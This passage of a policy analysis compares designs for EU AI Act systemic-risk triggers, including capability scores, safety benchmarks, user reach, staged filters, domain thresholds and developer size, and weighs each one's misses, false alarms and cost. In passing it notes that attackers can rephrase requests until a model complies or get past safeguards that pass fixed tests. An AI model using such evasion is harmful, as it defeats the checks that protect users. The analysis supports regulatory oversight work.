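A general-purpose model with extra training in virology could still fail to set off the trigger, because the first tier includes no biology test. The exception for high-risk uses would help only if the authority knew what the provider intended the model for.

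Vanschoren recommends classifying models on "a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, but does not specify whether a model must show both or only one. Requiring both would exempt a highly capable model that behaved well in tests, although Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities alone sufficient for classification. Requiring only one would fit the aim of finding dangerous models below the frontier. The Commission would probably have to designate those models individually under Annex XIII.

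The study cites a survey of 144 safety datasets and cautions that many such benchmarks cover narrow topics or contain unreliable questions written by AI models. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Developers lack common standards, and skilled attackers may get around safeguards that pass a fixed test. Vanschoren therefore wants human experts to probe models as well.

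It would also be hard to set a threshold for a safety test. A threshold at a 10% failure rate on AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, would cover many models. Some of the safety tests measure capability again. For example, the study lists METR's time horizon under loss of control, but a long time horizon shows that a model can work alone for longer, not that it tends to resist control.

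### Reach

A widely used model can cause harm without being especially capable. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a political bias that has little effect in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions of them. They consider such harms less severe than the possible misuse of frontier models, but "almost certainly" already happening.

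The Commission can already designate a model because of its impact. Annex XIII presumes a high impact once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, according to a summary by RTR, an Austrian regulator. Reaching that number does not automatically trigger the additional duties.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, such as by typing a question into a chatbot. This excludes people who only read an article written by AI. Every company that offers the model would report its monthly users in the EU, and the authority would add up the reports. A user would count only after sending more than a set number of requests, to exclude one-off visitors.

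Suppose a cloud company offers a model to 400 businesses through a programming interface, and one of them builds an app with two million users. The cloud company reports 400 users and the app's owner reports two million. The authority's total includes one extra user, the app's owner, which hardly matters. With only the cloud company's report, the authority would have missed almost everyone.

Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting duty to begin at thousands of users per company, which would cover hundreds of companies. The trigger would probably be in the millions of users per model. No good public data exists for setting either number, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first. They reject downloads and news coverage as substitutes because neither shows how many people use a model, and they reject surveys because most people do not know which version they are using.

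A reach trigger has two drawbacks that a capability score avoids. The authority learns the number of users only after release, and individual companies may be unable to calculate it. If three companies each serve 400,000 different users of the same open-weight model, the total passes one million, but none of them can tell from its own records, so the authority would have to notify the developer.

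The duties are also a poor match for problems such as bias. Protecting a model against theft does little to reduce bias, although the Code's risk assessments could include tests for it. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the benefits justify extending the duties to more providers. Their definition excludes a model that has few users but runs in a critical setting, such as a power grid.

### Staged designs

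An authority can reserve expensive tests for the models most likely to need them by filtering first on training compute and then on a capability score. A compute estimate is available before training, so it can trigger duties to notify the authority and protect the model from theft. The capability score is available when training ends and can trigger a full risk assessment. Tests for specific dangers would then determine the safeguards required before release.

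An invented example shows the saving and its price. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous.

| Stage | Dangerous models remaining | Harmless models remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before any filter | 20 | 980 |
| After the compute filter | 18 | 82 |
| After the capability score | 16 | 24 |

If the final tests cost $200,000 per model, the total falls from $200 million to $8 million. But the filters have exempted four dangerous models, because a staged design is an every-condition rule, and a model that misses one condition early is not examined further. Random checks would not help much, since testing 5% of the 900 models that the compute filter exempted would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two dangerous models among them.

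It would be better to set the early thresholds low and give models another way into the later stages. For instance, a model trained with little compute could still move to the second stage if it came close to the record on any benchmark.

A test used at any stage must also be worth the burden it imposes. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises a method by staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, based on the EU's legal principle of proportionality. An evaluation must provide enough information about a specific risk, no less burdensome alternative should provide comparable information, and the value of the information must justify the burden. An extra mathematics benchmark might fail the second requirement because an existing one provides comparable information, while a burdensome cyber test might meet it because no lighter test reveals the same danger.

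### A line for each domain

Developers' own safety frameworks generally consider dangerous capabilities separately. Vanschoren lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's 2025 measures under that system focused on preventing help with CBRN weapons, especially biological ones. A law could likewise set one threshold for cyberattacks and another for biology, each with its own duties.

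Setting a separate threshold for each domain resembles an any-test rule, but a false alarm is less disruptive. A mistaken biology result would trigger safeguards for biology without restricting the model's other uses. Separate thresholds would also have distinguished Claude Mythos Preview's advance in cyberattacks from its more limited ability to help create novel weapons.

The authority would need a valid test and a justified threshold for every domain, and would miss dangers it had not thought to include. It could also miss a model that scored just below two thresholds but was dangerous because it combined the two abilities. For example, a model with moderate hacking skill and a moderate ability to work alone might be more dangerous than either score suggests. Companies' current frameworks offer limited help because, as described earlier, most of their thresholds are written in words rather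 than numbers.

### Breadth combined with stability

Reynolds suggests illustrative governance tiers that require stable abilities as well as broad ones. He measures stability in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability measures whether a model's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern when testers add delays, remove tools or rephrase questions.
- Durable learning measures how much newly taught material a model retains after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions without tools.
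- Error decay measures whether a model makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts with feedback.

The overall stability score is the geometric mean of the scores for profile stability, durable learning and error decay. A model that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 on these gets 0.54, compared with a plain average of 0.67.

Requiring stability makes sense for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent, which is Reynolds's subject, but it makes less sense for a law about misuse, because an attacker needs the model to work only once. A model that retains nothing between sessions would score about 0.01 even with 0.9 on the other two measures, and would probably be exempt however well it could attack a computer network.

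Reynolds also recommends scoring models with weakened tools or none. A model that gets 90% with its tools and 45% without them would be scored at 45%, even though criminals could use the same tools. His tests would be more useful for duties on AI agents that operate for weeks with little supervision. He cautions that regulators should not set cut-offs for durable learning until researchers know how different models score.

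### A blend of safety and capability

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, combine a safety score with the Artificial Analysis index. Their safety score covers the four risks in the EU Code and draws on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. To make it harder for models to rely on memorised questions, they reword each one and place it in a realistic setting, such as an office task with documents. The formula is

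Score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the score on the Artificial Analysis index, and w is the weight on capability, which the user chooses. A higher result means less risk. Changing w can reverse the ranking of two models. The table uses the dashboard's average safety scores, 83.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their scores on version 4.3 of the index, 47 and 36.

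| Weight on capability | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 66.6 | 62.1 |
| 0.75 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 64.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears safer at weights up to about 0.64, and DeepSeek V4 Pro appears safer above that. A regulator would therefore have to set a fixed weight rather than leave it adjustable.

The dashboard can also show each model's worst response to every question instead of its average. This lowers the safety scores by 14 to 37 points and separates models with similar averages. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50. The worst case is more relevant if an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until the model complies.

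Using the blend as a trigger would bring back compensation. Suppose the law applied to models that scored below 60, with equal weights. A highly capable model with c = 60 and s = 95 would score 62 and be exempt, while a weak model with c = 10 and s = 35 would score 56 and be subject to the duties. Exempting the first model conflicts with the Commission's position that safeguards do not remove a highly capable model from the systemic-risk class.

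The formula would also carry over the instability of the Artificial Analysis index. When a change in the tests lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's index score from 59 to 47, its blended score at equal weights would have risen from 59 to 67. The model would have left the class even though it had not become safer or less capable.

Emmerson and colleagues designed the dashboard to help people inspect evidence, not to certify that a model is safe or complies with the law. Their checks support that caution. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten questions still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that people may read too much into a clear number.

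### Triggers based on the developer

A law can instead cover companies, for instance those whose revenue or spending on AI research passes a set amount. Companies record these figures in their accounts. They know before training whether the law applies, and nobody has to decide which version of a model to test. California already uses revenue alongside compute to determine which companies have the heaviest duties.

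Brundage and colleagues give a reason to look beyond individual models, although their proposal is about audits, not this kind of trigger. Risks also arise from a company's security, decision-making and internal use of AI, so a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Rules that apply to the whole company could cover these risks.

The weakness is that small companies can build powerful models. Röttger and colleagues reject revenue and staff numbers as thresholds for reporting reach because small companies may serve many users. Research spending is closer to the source of the risk than revenue, since a start-up may spend heavily on a powerful model long before it has many customers. But research spending is easier to dispute, because a company has to decide how much of its spending on chips, data and salaries counts as AI research, and could divide the work among subsidiaries.

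Company size is probably more useful for adjusting the duties than for triggering them. Regulators can use it to spare small firms paperwork they cannot afford, provided that the most serious safety duties still depend on the model.

### Comparing the designs

| Trigger | Main models missed | False alarms | Cost | Legal certainty | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single capability score | Specialists | Capable but harmless models | Low | High with a published formula | After training |
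| Every test | Specialists and models with one poor result | Few | Low, since testing can stop at the first failure | High, but easy to manipulate | After training |
| Any test | Models whose danger no test covers | Many, and more with each test | Moderate | High with published lines | After training |
| Capability and safety results | Depends on whether the law requires both | Depends on the same choice | High | Low until the tests mature | After training |
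| Reach | Dangerous models with few users | Popular but harmless models | Low | Low if several companies offer the model | After release |
| Stages | Models that an early filter exempts | Few | Moderate | Moderate | In steps, starting before training |
| Domain lines | Dangers without a test, or that combine abilities | Many, but with limited duties | High | Moderate | After training |
| Developer's size | Strong models from small companies | Weak models from large companies | Very low | High | Before training |

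The ratings are judgements, since no government has yet run these designs side by side. Any-test rules and domain lines miss the fewest specialist models but also produce many false alarms. A staged design offers the best balance of cost and accuracy if its early lines are low, because the expensive later tests can correct false alarms before the heaviest duties apply, but no later stage corrects an early exemption.

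### A single number as an entry test

Defenders of a single number can accept most of these criticisms and give it the smaller role described earlier, in which it only selects models for a full risk assessment. A false alarm would then require a provider to do some testing, but not to restrict a harmless product.

The 33-model table supports this reply for models with ordinary profiles. If the authority lowered the line from GPT-4o's score of 0.993 to Nova Pro's 0.739, it would cover 12 models, the 11 that match GPT-4o on at least two tests and Mistral Large. A lower line on one score would therefore cover almost the same models as four separate lines, but would leave out Llama 2 7B, whose mathematics result is implausible.

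Lowering the threshold is a poor way to cover specialized models. To cover the hypothetical programming model, the authority would have to set the threshold at −0.62, which would also cover 23 of the 33 models in the table. A better solution is to assess models, whatever their overall score, if they do exceptionally well in a dangerous field or if their providers have given them substantial extra training in one.
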